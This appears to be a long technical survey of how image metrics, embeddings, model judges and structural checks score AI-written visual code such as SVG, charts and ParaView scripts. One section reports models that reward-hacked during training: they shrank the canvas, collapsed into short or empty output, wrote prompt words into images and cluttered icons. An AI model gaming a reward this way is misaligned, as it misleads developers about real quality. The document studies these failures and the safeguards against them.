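| Codex | no | 95.1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 60.2 |
| | yes | 98.6 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 66.7 |

Claude Code's overall score rose by 11 points, far more than the variation between attempts, but its scaled SSIM and LPIPS barely changed, and its PSNR rose only slightly, from 21.0 to 22.1 decibels. Some of the 11 points may again come from efficiency, because the skill cut Claude Code's output by about three quarters. Codex's output fell by only a sixth and its score still rose by more than 6 points, so efficiency probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

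### Other ways to treat a failed task

Multiplying a model's average image score by the share of its scripts that ran makes models comparable over the same list of tasks, and FigCodeBench weights its image scores in a similar way. But the result combines the ability to write code that runs with the ability to match the reference image. A model that completes half the tasks with an average SSIM of 0.90 and one that completes 90% of them with an average SSIM of 0.50 both score 0.45. The first model's scripts fail more often because of programming errors, while the second model's images differ more from the references.

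A benchmark could instead enter a blank picture for each failure, because the user received nothing. With SSIM, this can reverse the ranking. Suppose a blank white canvas averages 0.85 against the 20 ChatVis references. Llama, with three pictures at 0.57 and 17 blanks, would score 0.81 and narrowly beat ChatVis, with 19 pictures at 0.80 and one blank. Against references with black backgrounds, the same canvas would score close to 0, so the penalty for failing would depend on the background.

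Comparing models only on tasks that all of them completed removes the selection problem, but it may leave very few tasks. In the ChatVis study, Llama's failures limit this shared set to at most three tasks. Adding another weak model could shrink the set further and change every other model's score. Comparing two models at a time keeps more of the data. ChatVis failed only one task, so it and o1 pro both completed at least nine of the same tasks.

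The published averages don't show whether ChatVis or o1 pro scored higher on the ten tasks o1 pro completed. On those tasks, o1 pro averaged an SSIM of 0.70. If ChatVis also completed all ten, its average on them could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1, depending on its scores for the other nine tasks it completed.

Someone may also want to know how good a model's pictures would be if all its scripts ran, for example because a programmer will fix the crashes. Replacing every missing SSIM score with 0, and then with 1, gives an approximate range for the average: 0.76 to 0.81 for ChatVis, 0.35 to 0.85 for o1 pro, and 0.09 to 0.94 for Llama. ChatVis's range is narrow because it is missing only one score. The ranges for o1 pro and Llama are too wide to answer the question.

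### What to put in a results table

A results table should have separate columns for the completion rate and the image scores, with the number of pictures beside each average. For o1 pro, the entry would be 10 of 20 tasks completed and an SSIM of 0.70 over 10 pictures. The scaled score of 0.35 can follow as a summary, but it shouldn't replace the other two. If models failed on different tasks, the table should also include each model's score on the tasks they all completed.

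"Completed" also needs a definition, because researchers use it, and the similar term "passed", in different ways. Peterka and colleagues use "pass" for a script that runs without errors, whereas Ai and colleagues also require a valid output. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues (2026) used 15 of the ParaView tasks and counted a trial as a pass if the judge gave it at least half of the available points. They separately reported the share of runs that finished without an error, so readers can tell crashes from poor pictures. A benchmark that uses SSIM could also count blank or nearly blank pictures separately, since they otherwise raise both the completion rate and the average score.

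Completion rates also depend on the number of attempts. ChatVis could revise a script after a crash, but the five models it was compared with could not, so part of its lead in completion comes from the extra attempts. Repeated runs of the same agent also vary. Claude Code passed 74% of the ParaView tasks on a typical attempt, 92% at least once in three attempts and 50% all three times. The 74% figure matters most to someone who will run the agent once, and the 50% figure to someone who needs it to work every time.

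The PSNR average needs a note on how it handles identical pictures. With a file of every task's outcome and scores, readers could calculate any of these alternatives, including the comparison on shared tasks, which can't be made from the published ChatVis averages.

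## What happens when a model is optimised against the score?

Benchmarks calculate SSIM or LPIPS on finished images, but developers also use such scores to change what a model draws. In a training loss, the score's derivative determines how each pixel should change. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. An agent can also compare its drafts with the reference to revise them or choose among them, often without further training.

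### Why code needs a reward instead of a loss

A score can serve as a loss only if every step from the network to the score is differentiable. This is true for networks that output pixels, such as those that remove noise. But a language model writes SVG code one token at a time, and a choice between tokens has no derivative. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, point out that existing differentiable SVG renderers don't solve this, because they only adjust the parameters of a small set of shapes.

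Even where SSIM can serve as a loss, *Understanding SSIM* warns that it may push training in the wrong direction. The formula supports this warning, although the warning doesn't come from training runs. If the reference window is black and the output is a uniform grey of level μ, SSIM is C₁ / (μ² + C₁). Its slope is about 20,000 times steeper at level 1.5 than at level 100, so training would correct an invisible error far more strongly than an obvious one. With squared error, the slope grows with the error, so larger errors get stronger corrections.

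A reward needs no derivative of the picture. Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several programs for the same input. A renderer draws each one, a formula scores it, and each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Programs are compared only with others for the same input, so the metric has to rank different pictures of the same target correctly. A system-level correlation doesn't test this.

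### Choosing among drafts

In *IntroSVG*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model produce five drawings for each of 10,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the drawings, and the researchers used the scores to pair better drawings with worse ones for further training. The finished model also grades its own renders and rewrites the code if the grade is too low.

*Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes Blender code, inspects the scene from several angles, describes how it differs from the reference and edits the code. The method uses neither training nor a fixed metric. In one case, a basketball cut into a table, and the agent compared heights of 0.7 and 0.8 before choosing 0.75.

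When a metric is used to pick the best of several drafts, the gain in quality depends on the metric's correlation r with quality among drafts for the same prompt. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of five drafts is on average 1.16 · r standard deviations better than a random one. A correlation of 0.695, which is SSIM's for chart edits in ChartSync, would give a gain of 0.81 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.14, the strength of LPIPS's agreement with ratings of SVG icons, would give 0.16. Both correlations were measured across images for many prompts, so these gains are only illustrations.

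In this calculation, choosing by score always helps a little. Problems start when the search reaches pictures unlike those on which researchers measured the correlation. Finished systems make a limited range of mistakes, which a metric may handle well, but optimisation favours any picture with a high score, even if it contains kinds of mistake that were not in the test. The search behind E-LPIPS found such pictures for LPIPS.

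*MIRA* (2025) demonstrates the effect without training. Image generators received prompts for black animals while an algorithm searched for bright images. After 50 steps, an earlier search method had produced unrealistic, almost white pictures. Brightness is a deliberately unsuitable reward, but SSIM has a comparable weakness. It rates a blank canvas above one with a line one pixel out of place, so a model that can't locate a line exactly may score best by leaving it out.

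Squared error rewards blur for a similar reason. Suppose a model can't tell which of two neighbouring columns contains a black line on a white background. If it guesses, the squared error in each row is either 0 or 2 · 255², which averages 255². Painting both columns mid-grey always gives 2 · 127.5², half the average error from guessing. The published accounts of SVG and chart training describe tiny, empty and cluttered pictures, but not this kind of blur.

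### Tiny, empty and cluttered pictures

Few cases are on record, and none of them involves a reward made up of SSIM or LPIPS alone. Rodriguez and colleagues give the most detailed account. They trained models to redraw images as SVG code, using a weighted sum of rewards for pixel similarity, DreamSim similarity and code length. For the pixel reward, they first rescale each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

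R_image = 1 − (1/N) · Σ (I − J)², limited to the range from −1 to 1

After this rescaling, the formula equals 2r − 1, where r is Pearson's correlation between the two images' pixels. A drawing in pale grey therefore scores as high as the same drawing in black.

The model learned to make the comparison easier by setting the canvas size in its SVG files to one unit by one. The training program rendered each drawing at that size and shrank the reference image to match, which removed nearly all the detail in which the two could differ. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the reference's size.

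The length reward led to another collapse. With L for the length of the generated code and L₀ for that of the reference code,

R_length = 1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)²

Code as long as the reference earns a length reward of 0.75, and code half as long or shorter earns the maximum of 1, so the formula doesn't stop the code from shrinking further. The programs kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. The researchers tried a reward of −1 for code below half the reference length, but training was more stable when they gave the length reward a weight of 0.1 at first and raised it gradually.

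A third shortcut appeared when the model drew from a text prompt and the reward was CLIP similarity between the prompt and the picture. The model wrote the prompt into the picture as text. The fix was to delete such text before scoring and to add a model judge to the reward.

*Back2Struct*, which converts diagrams into SVG code, reports a collapse into almost empty pictures. Its first reward was a sum:

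R = w₁ · rendered + w₂ · length + w₃ · similarity

The first term is 1 if the code renders and 0 if not, and the similarity compares DINO features. Any short, valid file earned the first term in full, and a blank canvas also earned some similarity to a mostly white diagram. The revised reward subtracts the similarity s₀ of a blank canvas and multiplies instead of adding:

R = rendered · (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀), with negative values set to 0

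If a blank canvas has a similarity of 0.4 and the drawing has 0.7, the drawing scores 0.5 and the blank canvas scores 0. The table shows results for the easiest third of the diagrams. A failed render receives the worst possible score.

| Training | Rendered (%) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.0 | 0.379 | 0.663 |
| Summed reward | 74.4 | 0.443 | 0.690 |
| Multiplied reward | 84.0 | 0.580 | 0.596 |

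With the summed reward, SSIM improved while LPIPS got worse. If files that failed to render count as 0 for SSIM, the average over rendered pictures fell from about 0.68 to 0.60, and the overall score rose only because more files rendered. Some of the extra pictures may show harder diagrams, so the fall could exaggerate how much the drawings got worse. For the multiplied reward, the same calculation gives an SSIM of 0.69 but an LPIPS of 0.52, compared with 0.40 before reinforcement learning. In a separate test on 200 diagrams, the final model's rendered easy pictures had an LPIPS of 0.40. The published figures therefore don't show how much the new reward improved the drawings and how much it just made more of them render.

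A model can also have the opposite problem and draw more shapes than it needs. *RefineSVG* (2026) combines a pixel reward that decays exponentially with squared error, a DINO similarity that counts as 0 below a threshold, and a reward for efficient code. It needed the code reward because the model tended to add redundant shapes that lengthened the code without improving the picture. Image metrics can't detect shapes hidden behind the visible ones.

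For web pages, *ReLook* (2025) describes a safeguard instead of an observed shortcut. A model judge scores screenshots taken at several moments, and the reward is zero if any screenshot is invalid. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to 80% during training.

Another common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from what it was before reinforcement learning. *VFIG* (2026), which also converts figures to SVG, uses such a penalty to prevent shortcuts. Rodriguez and colleagues removed theirs because it made the reward level off early.

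### The case for scoring pixels

Rodriguez and colleagues also provide good evidence for simple rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different rewards and tested it on about 500 difficult images.

| Reward | SSIM | LPIPS | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.784 | 0.174 | 0.926 |
| Squared error only | 0.883 | 0.109 | 0.959 |
| DreamSim only | 0.879 | 0.113 | 0.959 |
| All rewards combined | 0.885 | 0.108 | 0.960 |

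A reward based on squared error alone produced nearly all of the improvement, including on LPIPS and DINO similarity, which were not in the reward. A model that had only learned to exploit squared error would be unlikely to improve on all of these metrics.

These rewards also take little compute. Each training step used 64 programs for each of 32 images, so 500 steps required about a million scores. A formula always gives the same picture the same score, which keeps a judge's random variation out of the advantages. A formula is also fast enough to score unfinished drawings. *IR4RL* (2026) renders SVG and TikZ code after individual drawing commands and rewards each piece of code for the change in visual score. If a drawing improves and a later command covers part of it, the penalty applies to that command instead of the whole program.

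The meaning of words in an image also has no effect on a formula. A model judge can read the words, and CLIP responds to them too, but SSIM treats words that are missing from the reference as wrong pixels.

Charts give a further reason to compare pixels. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chart2SVG* that a small error in a mark or tick can change the data while barely changing how a network encodes the chart's overall meaning. Their visual reward is the average of SSIM, PSNR and the overlap between the non-background pixels of the generated and reference charts. PSNR is presumably rescaled first, since its values in decibels would otherwise swamp the other two. A separate code reward penalises invalid or needlessly long files.

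*Visual-ERM* (2026) supports the concern about features from whole images with an example of a chart that has a DINO similarity above 0.99 to the reference despite errors in the colour bar, the bubble positions and the vertical axis. But *VFIG* objects to pixel metrics on similar grounds, because a single wrong arrow or misplaced label barely changes the score. The two objections are compatible, since pixel rewards do respond to small shifts across the whole chart.

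Training against a model judge doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In Back2Struct's tests, about 56% of easy diagrams rendered before reinforcement learning, and the share was the same after training with rewards that relied on a language model to judge visual quality. But pixel rewards need a reference image, so they can't be used when a prompt such as "a friendly owl icon" has no single correct picture.

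### RULER and the cluttered icons

Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of open-ended prompt in *RULER*. They first collected 900 SVG pictures that three language models made from the same 300 prompts. Ten people gave each picture one overall grade from 0 to 100, and three others corrected grades they considered unreasonable. A model judge, GPT-5-mini, graded the pictures with a general rubric. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the human grades, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts aesthetic appeal and 0.55 for CLIP.

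The comparison within prompts matters more for training. Leaving out ties, the rubric ranked two pictures for the same prompt as people did about 88% of the time, and CLIP did so about 76% of the time. The test had no reference images and did not include SSIM or LPIPS. The rubric had an advantage because the raters were told to consider much the same qualities it covers. Each picture initially had only one rater, so the study doesn't show how closely two people would agree.

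For training, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a separate rubric for each of about 31,000 prompts, at a total cost of $2,013. Each rubric has six items covering meaning, visual quality and style. The model being trained, Qwen3-8B, drew eight pictures per prompt, and another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave each item a satisfaction score s between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted average:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Five of the items have a weight of 5, and composition has a weight of 4. The 0.79 correlation came from a different judge and different rubrics, so it doesn't directly validate the training reward.

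Ran and colleagues trained the same model with other rewards for comparison. The table shows the results for icons. GPT-5-mini assigned the rubric scores, and length is the average number of tokens in the SVG code.

| Reward | CLIP | Aesthetic score | Rubric score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 4.42 | 0.395 | 300 |
| CLIP, aesthetic and preference scores | 0.232 | 6.21 | 0.262 | 6,300 |
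| General rubric | 0.266 | 4.79 | 0.591 | 300 |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | 0.269 | 4.87 | 0.683 | 700 |

The combination of CLIP, aesthetic and preference scores led the model to cover its icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration. The aesthetic score rose sharply, while the CLIP score fell even though it was part of the reward. With a separate rubric for each prompt, the pictures had richer colours and more of the requested details, such as eyelashes or a honeycomb pattern.

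Models can also learn shortcuts when optimised against a rubric. Ran and colleagues tried a stricter rubric that focused on structure and dropped the style items. It penalised readable text, but the model increasingly wrote words from the prompt into its pictures. On illustrations, its rubric score was 0.536, compared with 0.693 for the standard version. Adding the words may have raised the score on other items by more than the penalty lowered it.

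### Checks outside the reward

A rising reward shows only that the model is getting better at earning the reward. *CharTide* (2026), which describes a system that turns charts into code, checks for reward hacking by dividing the rewards by the share of scripts that ran. The result kept rising during training, so the improvement didn't come only from fewer crashes. But it would also rise if the model had learned to exploit the visual reward, so the check is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the trend "strongly refutes" reward hacking.

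*Visual-ERM* trained chart models on existing text and image rewards, which rose quickly and then levelled off. It interprets the plateau as a sign of shortcuts, but a reward can also level off because the model has learned what it can.

Measures that were not part of the reward are more informative. On charts from a collection not used in training, Cui and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.702 for their larger model and 0.629 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other measures were not in the reward. On LPIPS the models are almost level, at 0.563 and 0.567, and on edge agreement the trained model leads by 0.299 to 0.266. Judged by SSIM alone, the trained model's advantage would look more consistent than it is.

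Metrics can also disagree after training. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests on icons, reinforcement learning improved their 7-billion-parameter model's LPIPS and DINO similarity but lowered its SSIM from 0.883 to 0.816. They attribute the drop to small shifts in thin black lines. But SSIM also fell on emojis, from 0.819 to 0.739, even though squared error improved and most emojis aren't thin line drawings. Without human ratings, it's unclear whether the lower SSIM on emojis reflects real damage.

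Ran and colleagues asked people to compare finished pictures for 150 prompts. The raters, who didn't know which system had drawn each picture, preferred RULER's to the untrained Qwen3-8B's by 122 to 14, with 14 ties. This is strong evidence that training improved the drawings. Against VectorFusion, a much slower method that optimises each picture separately, RULER won by only 73 to 64, a gap that chance could easily produce. Yet RULER scored well above VectorFusion on the rubric, by 0.683 to 0.510 on icons and 0.693 to 0.611 on illustrations. People never compared the models trained on different rewards, so the case for writing a separate rubric for each prompt still depends on a model judge.

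## Which measures judge visual correspondence better, and where do they fail?

SSIM and LPIPS compare two pictures position by position, so their scores change with small shifts but hardly reflect what a mark means. The alternatives use a summary of the whole image, a model's grades or a direct check of the content. Each catches errors that SSIM and LPIPS miss, but fails to catch others. Few studies have tested these measures against SSIM and LPIPS on the same rendered pictures, so much of the comparison is indirect.

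### Embeddings fitted to human choices

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a whole image. CLIP and SigLIP learn their embeddings by matching pictures with captions, while DINO learns from pictures alone. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

LPIPS subtracts the two images' features at each position. But an embedding has no separate entry for each position, so an object can move a little without changing an embedding-based score much.

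These networks didn't learn from human judgements of similarity. For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues collected such judgements for whole images. They had an image generator make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category. The pictures in each set differed in pose, viewpoint, colour or the number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was closer to the third, over up to ten rounds, and the researchers dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed. That left 20,019 sets with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

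DreamSim joins the embeddings from DINO, CLIP and an open version of CLIP into one long list. Its distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Training adjusts a small number of parameters to reduce the loss

L = max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen))

The loss is 0 once the picture that people rejected is at least 0.05 further from the reference than the one they chose.

DreamSim matched the human choice on 96.2% of held-out test sets. Its three embeddings reached 90.8% without DreamSim's training, and LPIPS did worse than either DINO or the open version of CLIP alone. But 80% of the original sets had been discarded, including most of the close calls. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, DreamSim led LPIPS by only about three percentage points.

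Fu and colleagues also altered the test pictures to see what affects DreamSim's choices. Replacing the main object with noise changed its choices more than replacing the background did. This could help with drawings on a large blank canvas. Mirroring the reference had less effect than removing its colour, shading or structure. That tolerance is reasonable for a photograph of a dog but not for a line chart, where mirroring makes a rising trend look like a falling one.

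### A correlation of 0.96 over twelve models

*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest result for embeddings on rendered output. Twelve models wrote Blender scripts for 212 kinds of object, working from a text description or four reference images. The researchers rendered each object from four directions and used SigLIP-2, a newer version of SigLIP, to compare the views with those of the reference object.

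Visitors to a public website saw two models' objects for the same prompt. They could pick one, call a tie or reject both. From about 3,100 votes, Gao and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, which chess also uses. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes, with ties counted as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Average SigLIP-2 similarity had a Pearson correlation of 0.964 with the ratings. For DINOv3, the Spearman correlation was 0.972.

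Crashes can't explain this agreement, because the votes and the averages cover only scripts that ran. The share of a model's scripts that ran has a correlation of 0.46 with its rating, calculated from the published model averages. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share, at 91%, but its rating of 1,006 was close to the average of 1,000.

The result is good evidence that SigLIP-2 can rank models on this kind of task. It doesn't show that SigLIP-2 would beat LPIPS or SSIM, because the study included neither. The votes also measured preference rather than likeness to the reference, so an attractive lobster could win without resembling the one in the reference.

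Averages for twelve models can't show that SigLIP-2 scores individual images well. The averages lie between 0.761 and 0.834, and a difference of 0.01 goes with about 53 Elo points. A model with that lead wins about 58% of the votes, so people still prefer the other model's object in roughly four comparisons out of ten. The averages don't show whether SigLIP-2 can identify those cases.

The formula that linked model averages to individual SVG pictures, r = R · √(p · q), shows how large the gap could be. If differences between models account for a tenth of the variation in both quality and similarity, and SigLIP-2 similarity doesn't separate one model's good objects from its bad ones, the correlation over single objects would be 0.964 · 0.1, or about 0.10. The true figure may be much higher, but there are too few votes to measure it. The 66 pairs of models and 424 prompts allow up to about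 28,000 comparisons, so most pairs of objects never received a vote. For SVG drawings, DINO similarity's correlation with human ratings was less than half as high over single pictures as over model averages.

### Numbers, text and exact position

Embeddings discard much of the detail that makes a chart correct. One common version of SigLIP-2 takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so a chart 1,600 pixels wide shrinks to about a quarter of its width, and a label 12 pixels high shrinks to about 3. Even if the label stays readable, changing it from 15 to 75 hardly changes a general description of the picture. Exact position is also hard to recover from one list of numbers for the whole image. This is how the flawed chart in *Visual-ERM* could get an almost perfect DINO similarity.

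*VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) separates overall likeness from content. In this benchmark, a model redraws a photograph or diagram as SVG code, and a second model answers questions about the original image after seeing only the rendered SVG. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 increasing amounts of help from programs that detect objects, trace their outlines and read text. The table shows results for 218 general questions, with both scores out of 100.

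| Help given to the model | SigLIP similarity | Score on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 37.5 |
| Object names and positions | 70.8 | 39.7 |
| Names, positions and outlines | 71.5 | 43.3 |
| All tools, including text | 71.6 | 54.1 |

Between the last two rows, embedding similarity rose by 0.1 points and the score on the questions rose by almost 11. Lin and colleagues point out that the two measures do tend to rise together across different models. Embedding similarity can therefore separate good systems from bad ones but still miss a large improvement in what readers can learn from a picture.

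### Twelve experts and three model judges

Unlike embeddings, a model judge can read labels and follow instructions about what matters. To validate the judge in SciVisAgentBench, Ai and colleagues had 12 scientific visualisation experts grade the same pictures with the same rubrics. The grading covered 21 tasks and 65 rubric items in total, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the pictures.

Three models from around the start of 2026 each graded everything five times. The table compares each model's average grades with the experts' averages. The last column shows how much a model's grades typically varied between runs.

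| Judge | Pearson | Spearman | Average error (points) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.808 | 0.830 | 1.54 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 | 0.815 | 1.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.764 | 0.789 | 1.69 | 0.44 |

The differences between the three correlations are too small to identify the best judge. If the 65 items were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's correlation of 0.806 would run from about 0.70 to 0.88. Items that describe the same picture aren't fully independent, so the real interval is wider. Ai and colleagues chose Claude for their benchmark, and the clearest reason to prefer Claude is that it varies little between runs.

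The experts' averages exclude two of the 12 experts. Agreement among all 12, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.669. Removing either of the two raised it noticeably, and removing both raised it to 0.719. Ai and colleagues describe the original level as insufficient, although it is just above 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Removing the people who disagree most will raise agreement in almost any group, so a new panel of experts would probably agree less than these ten did. The published correlations may also overstate how well the judges match expert opinion, because they compare the judges only with the ten experts who agreed more closely.

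The judges still come close to what one expert could achieve. Given the agreement among the ten, one person's grades should correlate with the average of the other nine at roughly 0.83. Two of the three judges reached 0.81, though they had the advantage of grades averaged over five runs.

Agreement among the judges was higher, at 0.817, but this doesn't make them more accurate than people. The figure comes from 15 sets of grades, five from each model, so it partly measures how well each model agrees with itself. Different models may also make the same mistakes. Ai and colleagues add that experts can disagree for good reasons, such as different scientific backgrounds.

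The published stability scores, from 0.929 to 0.975, also need careful reading. Each is 1 minus one-eleventh of the average standard deviation. A judge that picked every grade from 0 to 10 at random would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 and still score 0.71, while one that gave every picture a 5 would score a perfect 1. The standard deviations are easier to interpret. A typical variation of 0.27 points hardly matters on a ten-point scale, but 0.78 points could reverse the order of two similar pictures.

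Judges and experts agreed most on explicit, visible criteria, such as whether a structure had the right colour or opacity. They agreed less on overall quality and on items that require several steps of reasoning about the picture. It is therefore safer to let a model score an item such as "the tubes are coloured by speed" than one such as "the picture makes the flow easy to understand". The correlations are similar to the 0.83 for FigCodeBench's panel and the 0.79 for RULER's general rubric, although the pictures and raters differ.

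Validation results for one judge model don't carry over to another, even with the same prompt. In *Omni-I2C*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to rank three models' attempts to reproduce the same figure, with 50 figures per person. They then gave several judge models a prompt from an earlier chart benchmark. GPT-4.1's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.73 with the human rankings, compared with 0.60 for Qwen-VL-Max and 0.57 for Qwen3-VL-Plus. Researchers who use a judge model should therefore validate the exact model and prompt on their own kind of picture.

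### Questions that only the picture should answer

Asking a model to answer a question from the picture is more specific than asking it for a grade. If a chart should show 40 sales in March, the question might be how many sales March had, and a program can compare the answer with 40. The position, font and background don't matter as long as the model can read the chart. However, this method misses errors that no question covers.

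The results in *VCode* show why such a score needs an upper and a lower reference point. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 464 questions. It scored 61.7 out of 100 when it saw the original images, so a perfect redrawing would get about 62. GPT-5's drawings, the best that any model made without extra tools, scored 46.8. The score also depends on who answers. On the original images, people scored 50.4 and another model, GLM-4.5V, scored 75.5.

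The low end of the scale is unreliable when the answering model can guess. OmniSVG, a model specialised in vector graphics, scored 9.4 on the general questions but 43.8 on 146 university-level questions. That was higher than GPT-5's 42.5 and not far below the original images' 50.0. Many of these questions can probably be answered by elimination or from their wording. On 60 questions about depth and distance, GPT-5's drawings scored slightly higher than the originals, with about 40 correct answers compared with 38.

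Back2Struct's correction for blank pictures would help here too. If s₀ is the score with a blank picture and s₁ the score with the original, a corrected score is

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

If a blank picture scored 40 on the university-level questions, GPT-5's 42.5 would be only a quarter of the way from the blank picture's score to the original's. Questions about unpredictable details, such as the height of a particular bar, would keep s₀ low.

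### Comparing the structure behind the picture

A chart's data, labels and settings often exist as text before a program draws the chart, and comparing that text avoids the difficulty of reading an image. Vega-Lite, for example, describes a chart as a specification that lists the type of mark and which data field controls each axis, colour or size. The Spec Score in *VegaChat* compares two such specifications without a language model. It ignores titles and line colours, and gives partial credit if the marks differ but the data mapping is the same.

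For the data mapping, the score combines precision P, the share of the generated chart's entries that are correct, with recall R, the share of the reference's entries that the generated chart contains:

F₂ = 5 · P · R / (4 · P + R)

F₂ penalises missing information more than additions. Suppose the reference assigns fields to the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and colour. If the generated chart leaves out colour, P is 1, R is 2/3 and F₂ is 0.71. If it instead has all three assignments and a fourth that doesn't belong, P is 3/4, R is 1 and F₂ is 0.94.

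*VegaChat* compared four measures with human ratings of 171 charts, each rated by three people. The table gives Pearson correlations and 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | What it examines | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec Score | Both specifications | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| Vision Score | Both pictures and the prompt | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| MatPlotBench judge | Both pictures | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.79 |
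| SEVQ | The generated chart, with no reference | 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.58 |

GPT-4o did the grading for every measure except Spec Score. The intervals for the first three measures overlap widely, so a free and exactly repeatable comparison like Spec Score may be nearly as good as a model judge. But Spec Score's correlation covers only the charts that had a Vega-Lite specification, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others. The study didn't test SSIM, so these figures don't show an advantage over it. SSIM reached 0.695 on ChartSync's edited charts, but those charts could differ much less from their references.

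Two charts can give the same information even if their specifications are very different. In one case, the reference chart was drawn around a circle and the generated chart used a horizontal axis. The generated chart scored 0.6 out of 100 on Spec Score and 78 on Vision Score. The low score would be fair if the user had asked for a pie chart, but the prompt was a question that left the chart type open.

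For Python charts, a program can inspect the objects that the plotting library creates. In *From Charts to Code*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared eight properties of these objects and also had models judge the code and the finished charts. On editing tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 72 out of 100 for code and 33 for the picture. The scales aren't comparable, so the gap alone doesn't show which score is too generous. The scores for a small LLaVA model show more clearly that code can contain the right elements and still draw a very poor chart. When the model had to reproduce charts from images, a judge that read its code gave it 55, while a judge that saw the results gave it 3.

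The opposite failure occurs when an error in the code barely shows in the image. Zhou and colleagues made a checklist of the functions and parameters that each figure's code should contain, and had a model check which were present. Parameter scores were consistently lower than function scores. Some errors, such as a slightly wrong range for the points of a curve, were hard to see in the image. For molecules, the researchers converted the code into a list of chemical substructures and compared the lists, so two different ways of writing the same molecule could still match.

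Web pages offer similar access, because a browser can list each element with its text, position and colour. A program can match the elements of two pages and report, for example, that a button has moved 40 pixels. Robinson's dissertation does a simple version of this by counting structural edits.

A script can also check the saved settings of a ParaView scene. For some tasks, the right output is data and not a picture at all. SciVisAgentBench includes tasks in which an agent divides a dataset into regions, and Ai and colleagues score each pair of matching regions A and B with the Dice coefficient:

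Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If both regions have 100 cells and share 80 of them, the score is 0.80. The score doesn't depend on a model judge or on the colours the agent chose for the regions.

None of this is possible if the evaluator has only an image. Image generators return pixels without a specification, and an agent may save a screenshot but not the settings behind it. Text recognition can recover some labels, but its errors then affect the score. The two structures also have to be comparable. Spec Score can't compare a Vega-Lite chart with a Matplotlib script, and it may need revision when Vega-Lite changes. Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee a readable picture, because labels can overlap and one object can hide another.

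### Testing metrics on deliberate mistakes

A metric's correlation with human ratings doesn't show which errors it misses. To test for specific errors, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made pairs that differ in one known respect for *SVGFaith*. They deleted or recoloured elements of correct SVG drawings, swapped in similar-looking objects, or had a language model write a correct and an incorrect version. The 1,842 pairs cover eight kinds of error: forbidden content, colours on the wrong object, relative size, position, object identity, counting, missing parts and a single mistake in a long description. A metric has to choose between two pictures for one prompt in half of the pairs, and between two descriptions of one picture in the rest.

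Liang and colleagues also collected human choices between drawings from six real systems. For each of 2,000 pairs, three people judged which drawing fitted the prompt better, and were told to ignore visual polish. Removing ties and unreliable cases left 1,327 pairs. The researchers reviewed some labels because several metrics disagreed with them, then corrected 12 labels and removed 25 pairs. This favours the metrics slightly, but it can't have changed any metric's accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

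The table shows how often six of the measures made the right choice, in percent. Ties count as wrong, and guessing would score 50.

| Measure | Real drawings | Deliberate errors, two pictures | Deliberate errors, two descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.9 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 86.1 | 77.7 | 79.9 |
| HPS v2.1, which predicts human preferences | 84.1 | 80.8 | 70.3 |
| VQAScore, one question about the whole prompt | 79.8 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
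| Model judge (Qwen3.5-122B) | 75.4 | 90.2 | 85.7 |
| SVGFaith-Score | 89.8 | 96.5 | 96.6 |

The embedding measures did well on object identity but poorly on arrangement. CLIP scored the correct picture higher in only 45.5% of the position pairs, no better than guessing. HPS v2.1 got all 103 counting pairs right but only 44.7% of the forbidden-content pairs. It may give fuller pictures higher scores, which would explain both results, since the wrong picture was missing objects in many of the counting pairs and had extra ones in the forbidden-content pairs.

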